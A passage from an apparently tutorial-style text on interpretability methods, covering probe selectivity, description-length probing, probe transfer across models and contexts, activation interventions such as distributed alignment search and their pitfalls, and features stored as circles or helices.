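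High selectivity can mislead too. A linear probe that reads position instead of object can be highly selective, because reading position doesn't help it memorise random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, nevertheless takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Their measure is the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message can be shorter when the activations make the labels easier to predict.

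In the simpler of their two methods, the sender splits the labels into blocks and sends the first block without any prediction. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. The total length in bits is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one.

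Suppose each of 1,000 episodes is labeled "key" or "ball". The first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode. In one agent, the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 for the next 100 episodes and 0.95 for the remaining 800. These labels take about 0.15 and 0.07 bits each, so all 1,000 labels take 174 bits. In another agent, the probabilities are 0.6 for the next 100 episodes, 0.7 for the 200 after that and 0.95 for the last 600, so the total is 321 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the instruction is easier to find in the first agent.

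Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but describing the random tags took 75% more bits. Description length was also more stable than accuracy. The random seed affected which of the two upper layers had the higher accuracy, but layer 1 always had the shorter description.

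Their other method penalizes the probe's weights directly and removes units that don't improve the fit enough to offset the penalty. Of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, it kept 33 to 75 for the real tags and 137 to 481 for the random ones.

Description length also usually separated trained from untrained models. For parts of speech in a larger dataset, accuracy was 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a copy with random upper layers, while the block method gave description lengths of 192 and 294 kilobits. An exception was the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the two ways of measuring description length gave opposite results. The block method gave a shorter description for ELMo's second layer (55 kilobits) than for the random one (65), but the method that counts the probe's weights gave a slightly shorter description for the random layer (54.3) than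 for ELMo's (56.8).

### Is a better probe a better measurement?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that we should always use the most accurate probe we can find, however complex it is. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between the label T and the activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is our uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. A probe's expected loss on new data, measured in bits, can't be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus that loss is the minimum information the activations contain about the label. If keys and balls are equally common, H(T) is 1 bit. If a linear probe has a loss of 0.4 bits, the activations contain at least 0.6 bits about the object, and a larger probe with a loss of 0.1 bits raises that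 minimum to 0.9 bits. On this view, a probe can only learn the task if the activations contain the information, so we don't have to choose between saying that the activations encode the answer and saying that the probe has learned the task.

Pimentel and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of their argument. Processing an input can't add information about it, and no information is lost if every input produces different activations. The activations for a sentence then contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Even an agent with random weights could "contain" its instruction in this sense. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well the input determines the label, not what the model learned.

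They therefore measured how much more information the activations of BERT, a language model, provided than a vector for the word alone. For parts of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five of 11 languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was positive in all 11, but never more than about 12%. The six negative estimates for parts of speech can't be correct, because an activation that identifies the word must contain at least as much information as the word does, so even large probes had evidently missed some of that information.

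The two sides are measuring different things. Measuring how much information is present requires the best probe available, as Pimentel and colleagues say. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity and Voita and Titov's description length measure how easily a probe can extract that information, which Pimentel and colleagues agree is worth measuring. The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about ease of extraction, so it makes sense to test it with only linear probes. A nonlinear probe is still a useful comparison. If it does much better, as it did for black and white discs in Othello, the information is present but a single direction doesn't capture it.

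### A "key" probe that reads position

None of these measures reliably catches a correlated feature. Suppose that 90% of the keys in our training frames are on the left, 90% of the balls are on the right, and the two objects are equally common. A probe that answers "key" whenever the object is on the left will be right 90% of the time. It will get the same score on new episodes with the same imbalance. A balanced test set exposes it:

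| Test frames | Share of imbalanced set | Share of balanced set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key on the left | 45% | 25% | 100% |
| Key on the right | 5% | 25% | 0% |
| Ball on the left | 5% | 25% | 0% |
| Ball on the right | 45% | 25% | 100% |

Its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. We should also report the accuracy for each combination, because a probe that mixes the two features may have a reasonable average accuracy but fail on most keys on the right.

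A score of 50% here shows that the probe is bad, but the model may still have a direction for "key". Suppose one coordinate of the activations averages 1 for keys and −1 for balls, and another averages 3 for objects on the left and −3 for objects on the right. Both vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. In the imbalanced data, the average key is at (1, 2.4) and the average ball at (−1, −2.4), so a probe along the difference of means mostly measures position. It scores 90% on the imbalanced test set and 50% on the balanced one. If we balance the training set too, the difference of means becomes (2, 0), and the new probe scores 84% on all four combinations.

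We can also find a confound by holding out combinations of features. For example, we could train a probe on red balls, blue keys, and green objects of both kinds, then test it on red keys and blue balls. Every red object in the training frames is a ball and every blue object is a key, so a probe that relies on colour will get every held-out case wrong. This method only finds confounds we think to test for.

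### Moving a probe to another model

A probe that passes all these tests has passed them for only one dataset and one set of weights. *Context Matters* (Agarwal, Navani and Barez, 2025), the source of the layer-15 result that Lee and colleagues cite, examined how probing and steering generalise across scenarios for six behaviours in two models. The best layer for one scenario may not be the best for another, so a transfer test should use the same layer as well as the same direction.

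Further training can also move a direction. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a published version trained by reinforcement learning, using 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions. In each model, a single direction separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. But the difference-of-means directions before and after training had an average cosine of only 0.45 across layers, equivalent to an angle of about 63 degrees.

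The feature may be simpler than its label suggests. In an early version of the dataset, prompt length alone predicted the label with about 96.5% accuracy. Matching the lengths reduced this to 65%, but a classifier based on word counts still scored 96%. Nabi also fitted a new direction to the new model, so the study shows that the direction moved, but not that the old one stopped working.

Tsatsos took probes from four base models and applied each unchanged to two successors, a chat model and a model trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors, but the probes' area under the ROC curve changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main dataset.

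Geometry explains much of why an old probe can still work after a direction turns. If the direction turns by an angle θ into a part of the space that the probe ignores, the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the distance between the classes, which is 87% at 30 degrees and 45% at 63 degrees. If the classes started four standard deviations apart and their spread stays the same, the error rate would rise from 2.3% to 4.2% at 30 degrees and to about 18% at 63 degrees. In the models trained on written reasoning, the old probes kept 88–98% of the distance, more than this formula predicts, so the angle alone is a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

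The two studies' results on reinforcement learning differ. Tsatsos found that it had barely changed the available checkpoints, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 between activations before and after. Nabi found a larger shift but did not train the second model, so other differences between the two versions may have contributed.

How well a probe transfers between models also depends on the position in the sequence. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes for the authorship of a text. Moving a probe between a base model and its post-trained version reduced the separation between classes by at most 0.15 standard deviations on average while the models were reading the text. The probes transferred only partly at the positions where the models formed their answers. If an agent is trained further, we should therefore retest the probe both where the agent sees the key and where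 it acts.

### The same model in a new context

A direction found on one dataset can fail on another even when the model's weights stay the same. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 in area under the ROC curve on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes for five types of truth also worked on one another's data. But a probe trained on an unusual set of lies, where the experimenters had inverted what was expected of the model, scored about 0.28 on those five types, so it tended to rank false examples above true ones. Training on all the datasets together gave a direction that worked on all of them.

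In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal within a conversation. They trained a probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it some reversed answers. After a few turns, the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

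The remedy was the same as for keys and positions. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training set, so that the expected answer was no longer always the true one. The new direction remained fairly consistent for general questions in other conversations. But when they replayed a conversation where a model discussed its own consciousness, or one where it claimed spiritual powers, the ratings for questions on those topics still reversed. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the probe could reliably detect factuality, and persisted in later layers.

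In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma measured the angle between truth directions found with and without added context. In four language models, the two directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle ones. Middle layers may therefore be the best place to look for a direction that transfers between contexts, but Lampinen's results show that a direction can reverse even there. For a decision transformer, the requested return is part of the context, so we should test a "key" probe at several requested returns.

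### What each check rules out

None of these checks tests whether the model uses the direction.

| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes and layouts | Memorised cases | Correlations present in both sets |
| Untrained copy | A score due to the architecture and input alone | Whether training produced the intended feature or a correlated one |
| Raw-input probe | Answers that the same probe could read without the model | Answers that a stronger probe could compute from the input |
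| Shuffled labels | Leaks from training to test data | Whether the probe can learn the task itself |
| Control task | A probe that can memorise almost anything | Correlated features |
| Description length | High accuracy that takes a complex probe or many examples | Correlated features |
| Nonlinear probe | Mistaking a nonlinear representation for missing information | Whether the model learned the feature or merely preserved the input |
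| Balanced data and held-out combinations | Reliance on a known confound | Confounds that nobody has considered |
| New contexts and later checkpoints | A direction that works only where we fitted it | Contexts and training that we haven't tried |

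## Changing the direction and watching the output

A linear probe can read a feature that the model never uses. Suppose that changing an agent's instruction from ball to key moves its activation by (6, 0), but the logit difference between "left" and "right" depends only on the second coordinate. A probe on the first coordinate would always identify the instruction, yet changing that coordinate would not affect which way the agent turns. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite a real case in which a linear probe could read the moral framing of a text from a language model's activations, but the framing's direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction behind the model's judgements and had no measurable effect on them.

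Unused information can easily build up in the residual stream because whatever an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Testing whether the model uses a direction therefore requires changing that direction and watching the output.

### Four ways to change an activation

Let h be the activation and v the direction, a vector of length 1. In the toy embeddings we clustered earlier, the object direction is (1, 0), the key at position A is (3, 1) and the ball at A is (−3, 1). There are four common interventions:

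| Intervention | New activation | Result for the key at A |
|---|---|---|
| Add a multiple of the direction | h + αv | (−3, 1) if α = −6 |
| Reflect across the boundary | h − 2(h · v)v | (−3, 1) |
| Project the direction out | h − (h · v)v | (0, 1) |
| Swap in the component from another activation, s | h + ((s − h) · v)v | (−3, 1) if s is the ball at B, (−3, −1) |

Adding shifts every activation by the same amount, so the α that turns a key into a ball would move a ball to (−9, 1). Reflection works in both directions, but its formula assumes that the class boundary is at zero. If the boundary is at c, we use h − 2(h · v − c)v. Swapping takes the new value along v from a real input and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

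Reflection can overshoot if other features overlap with the direction. In our second toy example, where the position direction was not perpendicular to the object direction, the key at A was (3, 1) and the ball at A was (−1, 1). Reflecting the key gives (−3, 1), which matches neither ball, because part of the 3 came from position. Swapping in the component from the ball at A correctly gives (−1, 1), but using the ball at B gives (−3, 1) again. Swapping therefore works best between inputs that differ only in the feature we are testing.

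Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which direction to swap. Lee and colleagues write it as

h′ = Rᵀ[(I − Π)Rh + ΠRs],

where R is a learned rotation and Π keeps a fixed number of coordinates and sets the rest to zero. We rotate both activations, replace the chosen coordinates of h with those of s, and rotate back. With one coordinate, this is the swap in the table, and v is the corresponding row of R. To train R, we write down a simple algorithm, such as "turn towards the object that matches the instruction", and work out what it would do if only its instruction changed. Gradient descent then adjusts R until the model's output after a swap matches the algorithm's. A probe is fitted to activations alone, while DAS is fitted to the effect of the intervention, so a strong effect is less surprising from DAS.

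### The share of the logit difference restored

Suppose the agent's instruction is a key and the key is on the left. The logit difference between "left" and "right" is 4. When we really change the instruction to a ball, the difference is −4. When we keep the original input and intervene on the activation, it is −3. The share restored is

(clean − intervened) / (clean − changed) = (4 − (−3)) / (4 − (−4)) = 7/8 = 0.875.

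A score of 0 means no effect, 1 means the same effect as changing the input, and a negative score means the output moved the wrong way. Scores above 1 are possible but need an explanation.

Averaging this share over episodes can mislead if the denominator is sometimes small. Suppose that in a second episode the clean value is 0.1, the changed value is −0.1 and the intervention gives −0.5. The share for that episode is 3, so the average of the two shares is 1.94. Dividing the summed numerators by the summed denominators gives 7.6/8.2, or 0.93, which is a fairer summary.

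Some papers, including Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), instead divide the fall in the logit difference by its original value. On this scale, our example scores 7/4, or 175%, and 100% means the two answers have become equally likely. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 scores about 50% without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the scale in their paper, arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to the same signal, so one part can matter without changing the answer on its own. It makes sense to report both the logit difference and the share of answers that changed.

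### What to compare the effect with

A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so we should repeat the intervention with random directions, scaled so that the activation moves equally far. Suppose a push along the direction to which the output is most sensitive changes the logit difference by 8. In 256 dimensions, the cosine between that direction and a random one is typically about 1/16 in size, so a random push of the same length will typically change the logit difference by about 0.5, up or down. This comparison is quite lenient, because real activations vary mostly along a few directions. A stricter comparison uses the difference between the averages of two randomly labelled groups of activations, scaled to the same length.

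We also need to check that unrelated outputs stay the same. If we change the instruction while the agent is still walking down the corridor, it should keep moving forward. If it starts turning into the walls, the intervention has damaged something else.

The size of the change should be realistic. If keys have a value of 3 along the direction and balls have −3, we learn little about how the agent normally works by setting the value to −57. Trying several values between 3 and −3 is more informative, because we can see whether the logit difference moves steadily towards the other turn.

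Finally, we should predict the new output before intervening, because a change alone is weak evidence. Nanda and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's representation of the board and compared the results with those of the unedited network, rather than with edits along random directions. Their result is still convincing because the network's top moves had to match the legal moves on a particular new board, which a random edit would be very unlikely to achieve.

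### Activations that no input produces

Projecting out the object direction gave (0, 1), which is neither a key nor a ball. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common interventions produce activations that the model never produces naturally. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate hidden pathways, so the model gives the predicted output through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. The paper reduces the problem by training interventions to stay close to natural activations, but only in simple settings, and it offers no general method for telling harmful cases from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that such a method is hard to test because, in a real network, we don't know which interventions succeed for the right reason.

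A result can be valid even if the edited activation is unnatural. Edits to Othello-GPT's activations worked even for boards that can't occur in a game. Still, we can reduce the risk of a misleading result by swapping activations between matched inputs, and by measuring how far each edited activation is from the nearest real one with the intended feature. A large distance is a warning, but we can't tell from it whether later layers respond to the difference.

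### A dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues show how a swap can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, so x reaches the output through the third coordinate. The first coordinate varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. They call the second coordinate dormant because it is always 0, although a nonzero value would change the output.

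If the input is 1 and we swap in the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5, we add (2, 2, 0) to the activation (1, 0, 1) and get (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be for an input of 5, although the third coordinate hasn't changed. The difference between the two inputs' first coordinates has activated the second coordinate, which is normally dormant. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

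They found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences that name two people and end with one giving something to the other, and it had to predict the recipient's name. They used DAS to look for a direction that records which name came first, both in the hidden units of an MLP (a layer that processes each position separately) and in the residual stream:

| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
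|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, and most of the direction's effect disappeared.

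Wu and colleagues, whose group developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and argue that a good direction can also fail the same check. In the copying network, (0, 0, 1) is the direction that carries the number. The part of it that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that swapping along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5. However, they don't scale this vector to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires. With scaling, the output is 5 and the good direction passes. The misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes, so the check can't tell the two apart in a network with a single output.

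Their practical criticisms are stronger. They see the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find anything, and they object to a second experiment where Makelov and colleagues learned and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A learned direction needs many training examples and separate test examples. But the MLP result still shows a problem with relying on the size of an effect. Swapping all of the MLP's hidden units moved the output slightly the wrong way, so the MLP was not normally passing on the information that the learned direction seemed to control.

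### When part of an activation does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a more general explanation. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let g record how much the logit difference rises per unit of each coordinate. For small changes,

effect of swapping everything ≈ g · Δ,

effect of swapping along v ≈ (g · v)(v · Δ).

Suppose Δ is (1, 0) and g is (1, 1). Swapping everything has an effect of 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and g has an effect of about 1.21, and swapping along the perpendicular direction has an effect of about −0.21. These two effects add up to the full effect, so one can exceed it only if the other is negative. If g is (0, 1), swapping everything has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5, which is another example of the dormant pathway.

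DAS usually learns a direction by making the desired output as probable as possible, which favours these halfway directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and part of the sentence in six small language models. At 16,489 of them, changing the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than changing the whole activation. At 4,630 combinations, changing the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence, but changing the learned direction had a significant positive effect at 4,300 of these. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of changing the whole activation, most of the excess effect disappeared.

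Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether DAS has a larger effect than changing the input because the whole activation also carries other features, which could partly cancel the one being tested. They used sentences with singular and plural subjects. In the original pairs, both the noun and its number changed, while in new pairs only the number changed. Just before the output, the median effect of DAS was 1.17–2.09 times that of changing the input in the original pairs, depending on the model, and 1.20–2.14 times in the new ones. Cancelling by a change of noun therefore can't explain why DAS had the larger effect.

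They recommend reporting the effect of the whole activation next to that of any learned direction. If the whole activation has no effect, success with the direction doesn't show that the model uses that site. If the direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, the excess is not extra evidence, but it doesn't prove the direction wrong either. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than the whole activation, and Makelov and colleagues had other evidence that it was faithful to the model's computation.

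A simple difference of means avoids most of this problem. Across the sites that Tanyel and Ayvaz could compare, its total effect was 0.88 times that of the whole activation. Neither the difference of means nor the average gradient had a larger effect than the whole activation, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the whole activation's effect.

### Maps that can fit any network

DAS uses a rotation, which is linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers any reversible map between a network's activations and the variables of an algorithm. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a perfect match then always exists between a network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations and that, for any required output, each layer has some activation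 that produces it.

Flexible maps trained on the task of predicting the recipient's name matched an algorithm perfectly, even in language models with random weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of the model's training. A successful intervention with such a map therefore provides almost no evidence about the model.

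One reply is to test the map on new cases. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the flexible maps did badly. Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiment, their success roughly followed the model's own progress. This restriction is already part of the linear representation hypothesis, so we are not imposing it just to make the test work.

Linearity doesn't remove the problem entirely. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests the maps had partly learned the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps more flexible than a rotation can join unrelated features into a false pathway. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports a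 similar disagreement in neuroscience, where some researchers consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others too restrictive. Using a single direction makes such errors less likely than using a large subspace, but we still need to test the direction on new layouts and compare it with the whole activation.

### Erasing too much or too little

Projecting out a direction can damage other features. In the toy example with overlapping directions, removing (1, 0) changes the position contribution from (1, 1) to (0, 1). Projection can also leave the target feature in place if the activation contains another copy of it elsewhere.

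Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of error in BERT. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", hid the verb, and edited the activation to change whether the subject was singular or plural. Separate probes, trained on other sentences, then examined the edited activation. Completeness measures how close the probe's answer is to the intended one. Selectivity measures how little the edit changes a different feature, in this case the number of the nearby noun "keys". (This is a different meaning from Hewitt and Liang's.) Reliability combines completeness C and selectivity S:

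reliability = 2CS / (C + S).

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so its reliability is 0. Erasure should leave the probe evenly split between singular and plural. If the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, it is 0.3 away from an even split, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

At the last layer, the results for four of the six methods were:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
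|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation to the other side of several linear boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the activation until a nonlinear probe gives the new answer | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Projects out the directions of successive linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Projects out a subspace chosen to defeat linear probes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

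AlterRep, which replaces a value, worked much better than INLP, which erases it, even though both used the same linear classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that the low scores for erasure may reflect a problem with the probes as well as with the method. Every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so erasing it gave the probes activations unlike any in their training data.

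No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. A failed linear edit in a middle layer is therefore fairly weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature. These results come from one model and one grammatical task, but the checks are easy to apply elsewhere. For example, after editing an agent's instruction, we can use separate probes to check that the instruction has changed and that features such as position haven't.

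### Readable or not, effective or not

Combining the probe with the intervention gives four possible outcomes:

| Can a linear probe read the feature? | Does the output change as predicted? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Good evidence that the model represents the feature linearly and uses it, if the comparisons above also succeed |
| Yes | No | The information is present, but this intervention gives no evidence that the model uses it here |
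| No | Yes | The direction affects the output, but it may not represent the feature we named |
| No | No | No evidence for a linear representation at this layer and position |

If we can read a feature from an activation but changing it doesn't affect the output as expected, the model may already have used the feature in an earlier layer or copied it to another position. Makelov and colleagues mention backup components, which are normally inactive but can take over when we change an activation. We should try earlier layers and several positions, and swap the whole activation. If swapping the whole activation has no effect, this site probably doesn't affect the output on its own. If the swap does have an effect, our direction may be wrong or incomplete.

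If neither test succeeds, the feature may still be present at another site or in a nonlinear form. A nonlinear probe can check for the second possibility, as one did for the colours of Othello discs.

Results are easiest to misinterpret when pushing along a direction seems to change a feature that a probe can't read. If the corridor agent's last layer represents only the chosen turn, a probe can't read the instruction there, but pushing the activation towards "left" will still make the agent turn left. If we test only episodes with the key on the left, this will look exactly like changing the instruction from a ball to a key. When the key is on the right, the same push will still turn the agent left, towards the ball.

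## Groups that need more than one direction

So far, the agent's instruction has been either a key or a ball. If it can also be a box, a single direction has to put one of the three objects between the other two, and then no single threshold separates the middle one from both of the others. A poor score from a one-dimensional probe may therefore mean that the model stores the feature in two or more dimensions. The right probe to use instead depends on the shape the feature's values form.

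### Categories with several members

The simplest arrangement places all members of a category at the same distance from one another. Three objects could form an equilateral triangle, with the key at (1, 0), the ball at (−0.5, 0.87) and the box at (−0.5, −0.87). Four would form a regular tetrahedron. These shapes are called regular simplexes, and one with k corners needs k − 1 dimensions. Each member still has its own direction. For example, the dot product with (1, 0) is 1 for the key and −0.5 for the other two, so a threshold between those values detects keys.

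Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended their earlier theory of paired words to such categories in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They argue that moving an activation along the "animal" direction should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird words. Those odds depend on the difference between the output vectors for words such as "dog" and "eagle", so the animal direction must be perpendicular to that difference. For example, animal could be (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 1, 0), bird (2, −0.5, 0.87) and fish (2, −0.5, −0.87). The three subcategories form a triangle, and the vector from animal to each of them is perpendicular to the animal vector. They report this structure for 957 related concepts in the language model Gemma.

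Golechha's group also found this geometry for nonsense categories and random output vectors. Any few nearly perpendicular vectors of similar length are about equally far apart, so they form an almost regular simplex. The right angles also appear automatically if we estimate a category's vector by averaging its words' output vectors. Suppose 100 animal words have perpendicular output vectors of length 1, and 20 of the words are mammals. The animal average has a dot product of 1/100 with both itself and the mammal average, so the difference between the two averages is perpendicular to the animal average, whichever 20 words we choose.

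A better test, which random vectors would fail, would estimate the animal vector from half of the animal words and check whether the other half have higher values along it than vegetable words do.

### Days of the week on a circle

Some categories have an order. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. To see how this affects a probe, we can put Monday at (1, 0), place each later day a seventh of a turn further round, and number the days from 0 to 6. The estimates below come from a linear regression that predicts each day's number from its two coordinates.

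| Day | Position | Number | Estimate | Residual (number minus estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | 4 | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | 5 | 5.25 | −0.25 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 6 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

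The regression explains 66% of the variation in the numbers (R² = 0.66), but its estimates put the days in the wrong order: Tuesday, Wednesday, Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Friday, Saturday.

No other direction in the plane puts all seven days in order. Such a direction would need a positive dot product with each of the six steps from one day to the next. Each step points about 51 degrees further round than the one before, so the six steps span about 257 degrees. Vectors can all have a positive dot product with one direction only if they fit within less than 180 degrees. At most four consecutive steps do, so at most five consecutive days can be in order.

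A linear map with two outputs recovers both coordinates of a point on the circle, and the point's angle from the Monday axis gives the day. Engels and colleagues trained such a probe to predict the cosine and sine of each day's angle. They first reduced the activations to five principal components, because in thousands of dimensions some direction will put seven points in almost any order. Even on a circle, one direction is enough to distinguish a single day from the others. For example, the dot product with (1, 0) is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day.

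They then tested whether models use the circle to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. They replaced the activation's coordinates on the circle with those for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer's logit difference almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has a circle but answered only eight prompts correctly, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can do the task. A model can also have a circle and compute the answer in another way. Feucht and colleagues found in 2026 that a Llama model does this, using base-10 addition for problems about cyclic concepts.

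Some two-dimensional arrangements are just combinations of simpler features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after a rotation and a shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Suppose a gridworld agent represents facing north, east, south and west as (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Rotating these points by 45 degrees turns them into the four combinations of two yes-or-no features, which are independent if the agent faces each way equally often. The circle formed by the seven days of the week doesn't split this way.

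It is less clear whether the space between two days represents anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it equally far along a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of along the arc between them. Gupta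 and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

### Numbers on a spiral

Numbers have a size as well as repeating patterns such as the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the two in a formula for a model's activation at a number a between 0 and 99:

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

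C is a matrix fitted to the activations. The first term is a straight line, and each value of T adds a circle on which positions repeat every T numbers. For example, 7, 17 and 27 are at the same point on the T = 10 circle. A line and one circle together make an ordinary spiral, or helix, and the formula adds three more circles.

Circles are convenient for addition because adding two numbers means adding their angles. To find the last digit of 37 + 25, we turn 7/10 of the way round the T = 10 circle and then another 5/10. That makes one full turn and 2/10 of another, so the digit is 2. A linear map can read each number's position, but adding the angles involves multiplying their sines and cosines, so the model needs a nonlinear layer for this step.

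Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix formula in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They changed one number in an addition problem, then restored the original number's activation, or an approximation of it, and measured how much the original answer's logit rose. At the best layer, restoring the whole activation raised it by 8.34. The nine-term helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the first nine principal components and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial, so greater flexibility does not explain the helix's larger effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no relevant effect.

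The formula did worse than principal components on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers. Some of what it does capture needs only one direction. Size lies along a line, and whole numbers fall on only two points of the T = 2 circle, one for even numbers and one for odd.

### A code that a linear probe cannot read

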